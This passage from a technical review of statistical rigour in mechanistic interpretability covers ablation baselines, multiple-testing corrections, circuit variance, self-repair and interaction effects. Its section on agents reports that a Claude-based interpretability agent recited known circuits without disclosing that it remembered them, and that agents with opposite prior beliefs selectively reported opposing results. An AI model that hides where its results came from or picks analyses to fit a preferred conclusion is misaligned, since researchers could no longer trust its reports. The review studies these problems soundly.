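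They also ran their own test with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off a model's activations. They trained probes on BERT and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. In identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. The random copies probably did so well because the words themselves reveal much of the answer, and even random layers preserve that information.

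An uncorrected test is easy to fix, but here the effects were large and the baseline was wrong. Ablation is less prone to this error because a random network can't do the IOI task, so it has no performance to lose. More informative comparisons for an ablation study would be a partly trained snapshot of the same model, which Méloux and colleagues also suggest, and random sets of heads in the trained model.

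### Two thousand tests at once

Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B on four tasks and tests each drop in performance for significance at the 5% level. That makes 2,048 tests. If no head had any effect on any task, about 102 of them would still come out significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.000024 here. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it also discards many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. To keep that share at 5% or less:

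1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $0.05 \times k/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ that passes, and count that result and all smaller p-values as findings.

Here is the procedure for eight heads with invented p-values:

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Threshold | Below threshold? | Finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
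| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01875 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.03125 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.0375 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.04375 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.740 | 0.05 | No | No |

The head at rank 3 misses its own threshold but still counts as a finding because the head at rank 4 passes. There would be six findings without correction and one with the Bonferroni correction. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, which is plausible but not certain for heads tested on the same prompts.

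These corrections guard against calling a head important when its true damage is zero. But in a trained model, hardly any head has a true damage of exactly zero. With enough prompts, nearly all 2,048 tests will correctly come out significant, even if most of the damages are too small to matter. It is more useful to test whether a head's damage exceeds a stated size, or exceeds the damage from ablating other heads.

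### Why the top of a ranking is too high

Each measured damage is the true damage plus an error that depends on the prompts. Ranking the heads by measured damage favours those whose error happened to be positive. If 512 heads all had a true damage of zero and each measurement had a standard error of 0.02 nats, the top-ranked head would have a measured damage of about 0.06 nats on average.

When the heads really do differ, the top is still too high, but by less. If true damages vary around a mean $\bar d$ with variance $\tau^2$, the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and both follow normal curves, then a head with measured damage $d$ has an expected true damage of

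$$\bar d + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(d-\bar d)$$

With $\bar d = 0.03$, $\tau = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, a measured damage of 0.10 shrinks to about 0.08. Extreme damages are more common in practice than under a normal distribution, so the formula shrinks the estimate too much for a head whose true damage is extreme.

Held-out prompts avoid the need for a formula. The errors on new prompts are unrelated to why the researcher chose the heads, so they are as likely to be negative as positive. This works only once, because a researcher who sees a disappointing held-out result, changes the selection and tests again on the same prompts has used them for selection. If the selection prompts and the held-out prompts come from the same template, a head that matters only for that template will look equally strong on both.

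### What counts as one observation

Each prompt runs through both the intact and the ablated model, so the test should be paired, using the difference on each prompt. In the earlier example of four IOI prompts, ablating head A lowered the logit difference by 2.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.5. The mean drop is 2.25, with a standard error of 0.14. Treating the intact and ablated scores as independent groups gives a standard error of 1.01, seven times as large, because the prompts vary far more in difficulty than in the effect of the ablation.

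Pairing makes estimates more precise for free. Counting prompts from one template as independent makes them look more precise than they are. If $n$ prompts come in groups of $m$ per template, and $\rho$ is the correlation between damages within a group, they carry as much information about new templates as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts. With 1,500 prompts from 15 templates and a correlation of 0.2, that is only 72.

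The correlation may be high in practice. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement. In this task, a model must choose "is" after "the book on the table" and "are" after "the books". In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Researchers should therefore hold out whole templates rather than single prompts.

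A claim about GPT-2 small can rest on 10,000 prompts, but for a claim about language models in general, those prompts amount to one observation because they all test the same model. Huang reran the study on DistilGPT2 and says the result supports the procedure, but not the claim that the two models share a set of heads.

### Intervals, random sets and the floor under a p-value

A bootstrap interval shows how much an ablation result depends on the choice of prompts. To compute one, a program draws as many prompts as the study used, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the damage on this sample, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. If the prompts come from templates, the program should draw whole templates instead of individual prompts. If the study also used these prompts to choose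 which heads to ablate, each repeat has to choose the heads again, or the interval will be too narrow.

Random-set controls concern the choice of heads, not prompts. Huang's p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001, is the lowest possible with 1,000 random sets, so it shows little about how exceptional the five heads are. The selected set could be the most damaging of the 481,008,528 possible sets of five heads in GPT-2 small, or only in the top thousandth.

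A low p-value from comparing the top five heads with random sets of five shows at most that the ranking is repeatable. On the prompts used for selection, the p-value is uninformative because the top five beat every other five by construction. A ranking produced by luck would not carry over to held-out prompts, so the test is useful there. But the top five will beat random sets whenever heads differ consistently in how much they matter, whatever those heads do. To show more, the comparison should use control heads chosen by the same search, such as the top five for a different task.

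The floor is a serious obstacle when a study makes many comparisons. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), on models that take both images and text, compared sets of heads with 20 random sets in each of 12 settings, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.048. Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, requires the smallest of 12 p-values to be at most 0.0042, so no result could have passed. With 250 random sets, which the paper used for two of the settings, the floor is 0.0040, just low enough for a result to pass. For the 2,048 tests above, Bonferroni's correction would require at least 40,959 draws.

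*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) used only five random sets per test, which makes the lowest possible p-value 0.17, and reported z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result lies from the controls' mean. Z-scores have no such floor, but using them this way assumes that the damage from random sets follows a normal curve. Even if it does, five values estimate the standard deviation so roughly that a z-score has to reach about 3.0, rather than the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level. The damage from random sets drawn from early layers can vary especially widely, so a handful of these sets is a poor guide.

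### How much circuits change from sample to sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the choice of data affects automatically found circuits. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject–verb agreement and completing a span of years.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a single edge typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

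They then reran the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Share of prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
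| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

The order of the rows is odd because a bootstrap sample imitates a new sample from the same source, so the first two figures should be close. The gap between them suggests that the set-ups differed in some other way. The three averages also don't all cover the same tasks, since there were no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement.

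Changing the search settings had a greater effect. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant's circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.071 with the most typical circuit. The two circuits had nine and six edges and shared one. However, all seven circuits in that comparison gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that reproduce the model's answers.

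Two replies from June 2026 accept that circuits vary but disagree about what the variation means. Wu and colleagues reduced the variation between samples with a better approximation. They attribute the variation between phrasings to the model, which they think uses different circuits for different templates. They also explain the absurd faithfulness scores that Miller and colleagues found on some prompts. Calculating faithfulness involves dividing by the size of the model's own response, which is close to zero on those prompts.

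*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models to compare what the resulting circuits can do. It did this three times per model for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with rare words also helped with common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the paper also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and its method detected the difference.

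The two replies are compatible, since one varied the template and the other varied only the words. But the second shows that low overlap between circuits is not enough to establish separate mechanisms. Anyone who finds two different circuits should first test each on the other's prompts.

### When several answers fit

More data reduces sampling error, but it can't single out one explanation if several fit the model equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

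In one study, researchers deleted parts of a network in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each sub-network could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also worked in the other direction, taking two algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each algorithm.

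The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This offers some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same parts. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

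*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a model with two parts, A and B. Both copy the input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher ablates either part to zero and keeps the other, the output is still correct. A alone, B alone, and both together are therefore all faithful explanations, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't distinguish A from B. The researcher can resolve this by setting A to 1 when $X$ is 0. The output changes to 1, so A must be part of the explanation, and the same test shows that B must be too.

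This is a good argument for changing components to other meaningful values as well as removing them. Changing the values doesn't fully solve the problem, because the 159 places in the XOR network had already passed tests of that kind.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Replacing five given heads with their means does a definite amount of damage on a given population of prompts, and a researcher can estimate that amount as precisely as needed. The claim at risk is that those heads are *the* circuit. Méloux and colleagues concede that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that works.

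### Formal tests of whole circuits

Researchers had tried to apply hypothesis tests to circuits before this. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
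- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it. Because this means testing many edges, they applied the Bonferroni correction.

They tested six published circuits. The two from transformers compiled from a program passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a toy transformer passed the tests for independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the test for minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for IOI and for spans of years, failed all three. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, or about half from the years circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

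The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 lower than the model's on every prompt would fail it, even though that difference is too small to matter. Equivalence is also the null hypothesis, so a circuit can pass because there were too few prompts to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

Shi and colleagues therefore added easier tests against random circuits. The IOI circuit was more faithful than most random circuits, even when those contained 90% of the model's edges. They conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. Their work has held up best as a demonstration that significance depends on the comparison, since the same IOI circuit fails the test against the full model but easily passes the one against random circuits.

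### Many analyses, one report

Statistical tests assume that the researcher chose the analysis before seeing the results, but an ablation study offers many analyses to choose from. For example, four replacements, three scores, two options for which token positions to ablate and five sets of templates make 120 analyses of the same head. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would be almost certain. The analyses overlap, so the true risk is lower, but still far above 5%.

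A person would rarely run all 120, but an AI agent can, and agents already do this kind of work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits, and it ran patching experiments and inspected attention patterns to work out what each component did. It analysed every component three times and made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 per analysis.

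Claude's descriptions often matched the published ones, but it may have been recalling them. When asked directly, without any experiments, it could recite the IOI circuit, including the head numbers, yet it never mentioned this during the analysis. An agent's "rediscovery" of a famous circuit is therefore not an independent replication. Memory can't explain everything, though, because the agent's accuracy fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues replaced most of its experimental results with shuffled ones.

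Results also varied considerably from run to run, so a user could repeat the analysis and keep the version they like. In one case, the agent could not consistently confirm an earlier paper's report that head 2.6 in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model attends to the previous token. The agent seems to have been right and the report doubtful, since Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

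The best evidence on selective reporting by agents comes from other sciences. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents the same data and question but different prior beliefs, such as that immigration raises or lowers support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions, even though 86% of their reports passed a methodological review by another AI. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so all 120 analyses of the head would cost about $200.

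*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that two coding agents barely changed their estimates when told to look for results that supported a hypothesis, though one of them still changed its verdict.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. It works poorly here because, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out, anyone can run a released model as often as they like before writing the plan. The paper proposes registering the plan for a model that isn't out yet. Researchers running an ablation study could similarly fix their code and success criteria in advance, then apply them to a newly trained model.

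Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses and logging them all. This should suit ablation well, because a researcher with GPT-2 small can often run every combination of analysis choices in an afternoon and publish the whole distribution of results, whereas social scientists may argue over which of 100 statistical models is defensible.

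### When a large effect is enough

Many researchers would reply that the important effects are too large to need this statistical treatment. When Bair and colleagues zeroed five heads in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.6% to 22.1%. The test has 1,319 questions, so the fall is nearly 40 times its standard error, even without pairing the results by question. Removing those heads would still be found to lower the score sharply after any correction for multiple tests.

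The reply is right when the effect is much larger than the variation between prompts and between random sets, when it recurs on prompts not used in the selection, and when the claim is only that the ablation does damage. In that case, repeating the experiment with new templates or another dataset is a better use of time than refining the p-value.

It doesn't help with heads further down a list, whose effects are small and whose order is partly due to chance, or with a claim that one effect is larger than another. It also doesn't help when the baseline is wrong. The trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin but still couldn't be distinguished from random networks. Likewise, zeroing head 1.29 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the mathematics score more than removing any set of five selective heads, but it also ruined programming performance.

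## Whether other parts make up for the one removed

Zeroing head 1.29 in Llama-3.1-8B does so much damage that the model clearly depends on it. When removing a head does little damage, the result is harder to interpret. The head may do very little, or it may do a lot, but later components change their output after its removal and the model still gives the right answer. Researchers call this self-repair. If self-repair is common, a ranking of heads by damage will miss some important ones.

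Researchers disagree about what the later components are doing. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.3. A spare head may have supplied the missing 0.7, in which case the 0.3 drop understates what the ablated head did in the intact model. Or a later component may have been subtracting 0.7 in response to the head and stopped when the head was removed. In that case, the intact model gained only 0.3 from the head, and the drop measures the head's net effect accurately.

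### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in GPT-2 small while checking that they had identified every name mover head. These heads copy the right name to the end of an IOI prompt, yet ablating all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

They then searched the damaged model for heads with a strong direct influence on the logits and called the top eight backup name movers, a label that describes what these heads do after the ablation. In the intact model, the eight don't all do the same job. Four already behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

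A smaller circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit, which was off by 0.46. Measuring faithfulness therefore didn't reveal that these heads mattered. Wang and colleagues could see the omission only when they removed further heads from both the model and the smaller circuit, and the model kept much more of its performance.

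They guessed that the cause was dropout during training, which rewards a model for coping without some of its parts.

### The Hydra effect

Self-repair does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers by resampling, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays.

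They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own term in the final sum adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The damage is how much that logit falls when the layer is removed, including the effect of any changes in later layers. For most layers and prompts, the damage was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers would lose an input they rely on.

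In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in the response, and nearly all of it came from MLPs.

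McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of response with a toy model in which the output is the sum of two parts. Here are their cases with an input of 1:

| | Part 1, intact | Part 2, intact | Output, intact | Part 2 after ablating part 1 | Output after ablating part 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both rows, the damage is zero and part 2 rises by 1. The rows differ only in what part 2 was doing before the ablation, so a researcher who looks only for components that changed can't tell them apart.

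### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a clear case of erasure in GPT-2 small. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, lowers the logit of the right name. This behaviour is easier to understand on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

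To test how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output except the suppression of words the model was already predicting. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

Copy suppression produces self-repair automatically. When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts the right name less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. On IOI, the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total self-repair after the name movers were ablated.

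That leaves 61%, and the backup heads work differently. When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it. McDougall and colleagues also removed the part of the signal reaching these heads that directly raises the name's logit. Most backup heads hardly responded, so they must respond to something else in the name movers' output, which McDougall and colleagues did not identify.

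### Partial, noisy and partly due to normalisation

These studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They define self-repair as the direct effect a head loses when ablated minus the resulting damage, so a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and damage of 0.2 has self-repair of 0.3.

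Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated and gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70%", would describe the effect.

In Pythia 1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so no head or MLP receives the output of the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation step can compensate for removing one of them. This step divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length before the model computes the logits.

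Let $d$ be the head's direct effect, $\ell$ the logit of the right token, and $S$ and $S'$ the divisor before and after the ablation. If the replacement has no direct effect of its own, the damage from removing a last-layer head is

$$\frac{S}{S'}\,d-\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.5, $\ell$ is 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02. The damage is then 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21. The 2% change hides more than half of the head's effect because it enlarges the whole logit, not just the head's share. The divisor tends to shrink because components often push the final vector in similar directions, so removing one makes the vector shorter.

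In one late head of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They call this figure a rough indication, since they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. (Elsewhere the paper gives 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

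Another part of the repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer that had been counteracting the head. In Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied with the prompt. For a head in the smaller Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

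Partial repair may not be a serious problem for someone building a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head may still clear the threshold even if repair halves the damage measured when it is removed. Heads near the threshold are more likely to be missed, especially if repair is stronger for some heads than for others. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed seems the better precaution because it removes this source of repair whatever replaces the head's output.

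They also report, anecdotally, that other components do not seem to make up for the loss of previous-token and induction heads. If so, when ablating a single induction head in GPT-2 small does little damage, it is probably because the other induction heads work just as they did before.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model, and ablation only releases this opposition. An ordinary ablation can't show this because it uses a single replacement value, so they vary the signal in steps.

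In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. The score is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. In each of four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner prompt reduced the score by 53% to 57%.

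Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Ahmad and colleagues define

$$m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a(x')-a(x)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the contrast between the two prompts, not damage. The dose $\lambda$ is a scale on which the original activation is +1, the midpoint is 0 and the partner's activation is −1. Since the original is $m-\Delta/2$ and the partner's is $m+\Delta/2$, the activation at any dose is $m-\lambda\Delta/2$. Setting this equal to a replacement value $v$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

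$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the activation is 3 on the original prompt and −1 on its partner, so $m=1$ and $\Delta=-4$. Replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−4) = −0.5. Zero ablation therefore removes the neuron's evidence for the right answer and goes past neutral, halfway to the evidence for the opposite answer. On the partner prompt, $\Delta=+4$, so zero ablation gives a dose of +0.5 and leaves half of the evidence in place.

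The dose can also be extreme. If the activations were 1.2 and 0.8, the midpoint would still be 1, but the contrast would be −0.4 and zero ablation would give a dose of −5. Mean ablation has the same problem on pairs with a small contrast, and in Ahmad and colleagues' data its doses reached 5.1 in magnitude. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near +1 if the sampled prompt has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite answer, with roughly equal odds.

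They then measured how other components respond. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced a later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where they had disturbed the core to the same degree. The resulting drop in the score is the component's contribution $E$, which is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they propose the law

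$$E=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the contribution with the core at neutral and $\gamma$ is the strength of the component's link to the core. A component with positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and contributes less as that signal fades. A component with negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the signal fades. The fitted lines for three neurons in the Mistral model give these contributions:

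| Neuron | Own | $\gamma$ | Intact ($\lambda=1$) | Neutral ($\lambda=0$) | Opposite ($\lambda=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24, no. 5072 (relay) | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.028 |
| Layer 31, no. 8773 (counterweight) | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| Layer 24, no. 4907 (counterweight) | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core can influence, 54 of them single MLP neurons and most of the others parts of attention heads. Of these, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero after correction for multiple tests. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured new doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance at the new doses.

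They repeated the test on IOI in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and 300 prompt pairs. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights, including five of the backup name movers. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, was by far the strongest, with a slope of −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next. The heads that the core can't affect had no reliable slope.

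Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that head 10.7 was passing the core's signal to head 11.10. When they controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the curve straightened and the slope nearly quadrupled. This is good evidence that an irregular response can come from a simple link with another component in between.

### Released or recruited

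The claim that ablation recruits nothing has to mean that the compensating components were already counteracting the core in the intact model. It isn't enough for the links between components to be "standing" in the sense that they existed before the ablation, because that is true of every link when a trained model's weights don't change.

A negative slope doesn't establish that. Neuron 8773 in the table fits the claim well, since it opposes the right answer in the intact model and opposes it less as the core's signal fades. But neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right answer once the core is neutral, as a backup would, yet it also counts as a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues could reply that its own support and its link to the core cancel out in the intact model, but that describes the same numbers in different words.

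By their fitted values, 33 of the 52 counterweights still oppose the right answer when the core is at neutral, and 19 support it. The six with the steepest slopes are all among the 33, so release better describes the strongest responses on this task. It is a much less convincing description of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because McDougall and colleagues found that these heads do not have large negative effects in the intact model but begin to contribute after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results do not rule out components that are inactive at first and become active only under ablation.

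The claim that the response is linear is also weaker than it first appears. On the true-or-false task, a direction counted as following the law if its slope differed from zero, even if a line fitted it poorly. The two extra doses lie between doses used for the fit, and drawing a straight line between the neighbouring measurements predicted the responses there better than the fitted line did. The curvature is small, so the fitted line is a useful approximation, but other smooth curves would pass the same test. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1.

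The evidence is also narrow because it comes mainly from one task and from directions that Ahmad and colleagues chose because they raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "wrong". This makes it easy to find a component that writes directly against the verdict, but perhaps not a backup that works through other components. In the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, the counterweights restored only 6% to 11% of the score that disturbing the core had removed, far less than the 70% McGrath and colleagues reported or the near-complete recovery on IOI. The studies measure recovery differently, but a mechanism this weak may not have produced the larger effects.

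Nor does the account replace normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked, but they had swapped the core's signal for its opposite, which need not shorten the final vector. They say themselves that the check doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component. They also did not repeat Rushing and Nanda's experiment on ordinary text, where there are no partner prompts from which to define a dose. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues approach backup heads through interaction effects instead.)

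A researcher could distinguish release from recruitment by removing the suspected backup from the intact model, then removing it again with the core already neutralized. If the component had been suppressing the right answer (release), the first removal should raise the score. If it was inactive until the core was ablated (recruitment), the first removal should change nothing and the second should lower the score. GPT-2 small is small enough to test every head and MLP neuron after the name movers this way, without first selecting components by their vocabulary.

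Researchers would then need to test the components that pass as backups at more doses between 1 and 0, measuring each prompt separately. A component that switches on at a threshold should stay flat at first and then rise. The threshold may differ between prompts, so averaging over hundreds of them, as Ahmad and colleagues did, could smooth many sharp bends into one slope.

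## Whether the effects of single parts add up

The damage from ablating a head can depend on what the other heads are doing, as it does with backup heads. When it does, the damage measured for each head alone doesn't predict what happens when a researcher ablates several together. A one-at-a-time sweep doesn't test for this, because it leaves every other head intact. Random-mask regression does ablate heads together, but it assumes that their damages add. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* states this assumption, treating interactions between heads as noise and claiming only that the effects of the few heads that matter for a task are roughly additive.

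Critics think interactions are large enough to make rankings of components unreliable. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case, arguing that the usual measurement of a single component already contains an interaction, so a ranking can mislead even when researchers ablate only one head at a time.

### Taking a component away and putting it back

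Researchers call the two directions of activation patching noising and denoising. Noising patches a component from the counterfactual prompt $x'$ into the run on the original prompt $x$, and denoising does the reverse. Write $c(x)$ for the output of component $c$ on prompt $x$, and let $s$ always be the score for the original prompt's right answer. The two effects are

$$\text{NIE} = s(x) - s(x;\, c \leftarrow c(x')), \qquad \text{PIE} = s(x';\, c \leftarrow c(x)) - s(x')$$

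The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the damage from patching the component. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is how much of the score the component brings back by itself. The difference between them is the interaction term (INT), which takes four runs of the model:

$$\text{INT} = s(x) - s(x;\, c \leftarrow c(x')) - s(x';\, c \leftarrow c(x)) + s(x')$$

So NIE = PIE + INT. The names come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics used to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. Usage varies, and Judea Pearl's original "natural indirect effect" is the quantity called "pure" here, so checking a paper's formula is safer than relying on its terms.

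Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and the experimenter patches only head A.

| How the score depends on A and B | Original | Original, A noised | Counterfactual, A restored | Counterfactual | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if either outputs 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 only if both output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
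| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, noising doesn't detect head A's role because B can still perform the task. In the second row, denoising doesn't detect it because A has no effect without B. Noising and denoising give the same result only in the last row, where the effects of A and B add up.

### When the interaction term is small

The interaction term depends on how different the two prompts are. Let the score be the product of a head's output $m$ and a number $b$ that stands for everything else in the model, and let $m'$ and $b'$ be their values on the counterfactual prompt. Then

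$$\text{INT} = (m-m')(b-b')$$

The score here is the product of $m$ and $b$. If $m$ falls from 3 to 1 and $b$ from 2 to 1, NIE is 4, PIE is 2 and INT is 2, which is half of the NIE. If a closer counterfactual halves both changes, NIE is 2, PIE is 1.5 and INT is 0.5, which is a quarter of the NIE. If the score were a weighted sum of $m$ and $b$, INT would be zero however different the prompts were.

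Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove more generally that INT is at most the product of three quantities: the size of the change in the component's output, the size of the change in everything that bypasses the component at that layer, and the greatest curvature of the score in the region between the four runs. When the later layers are nearly linear, this curvature is low, so INT is small.

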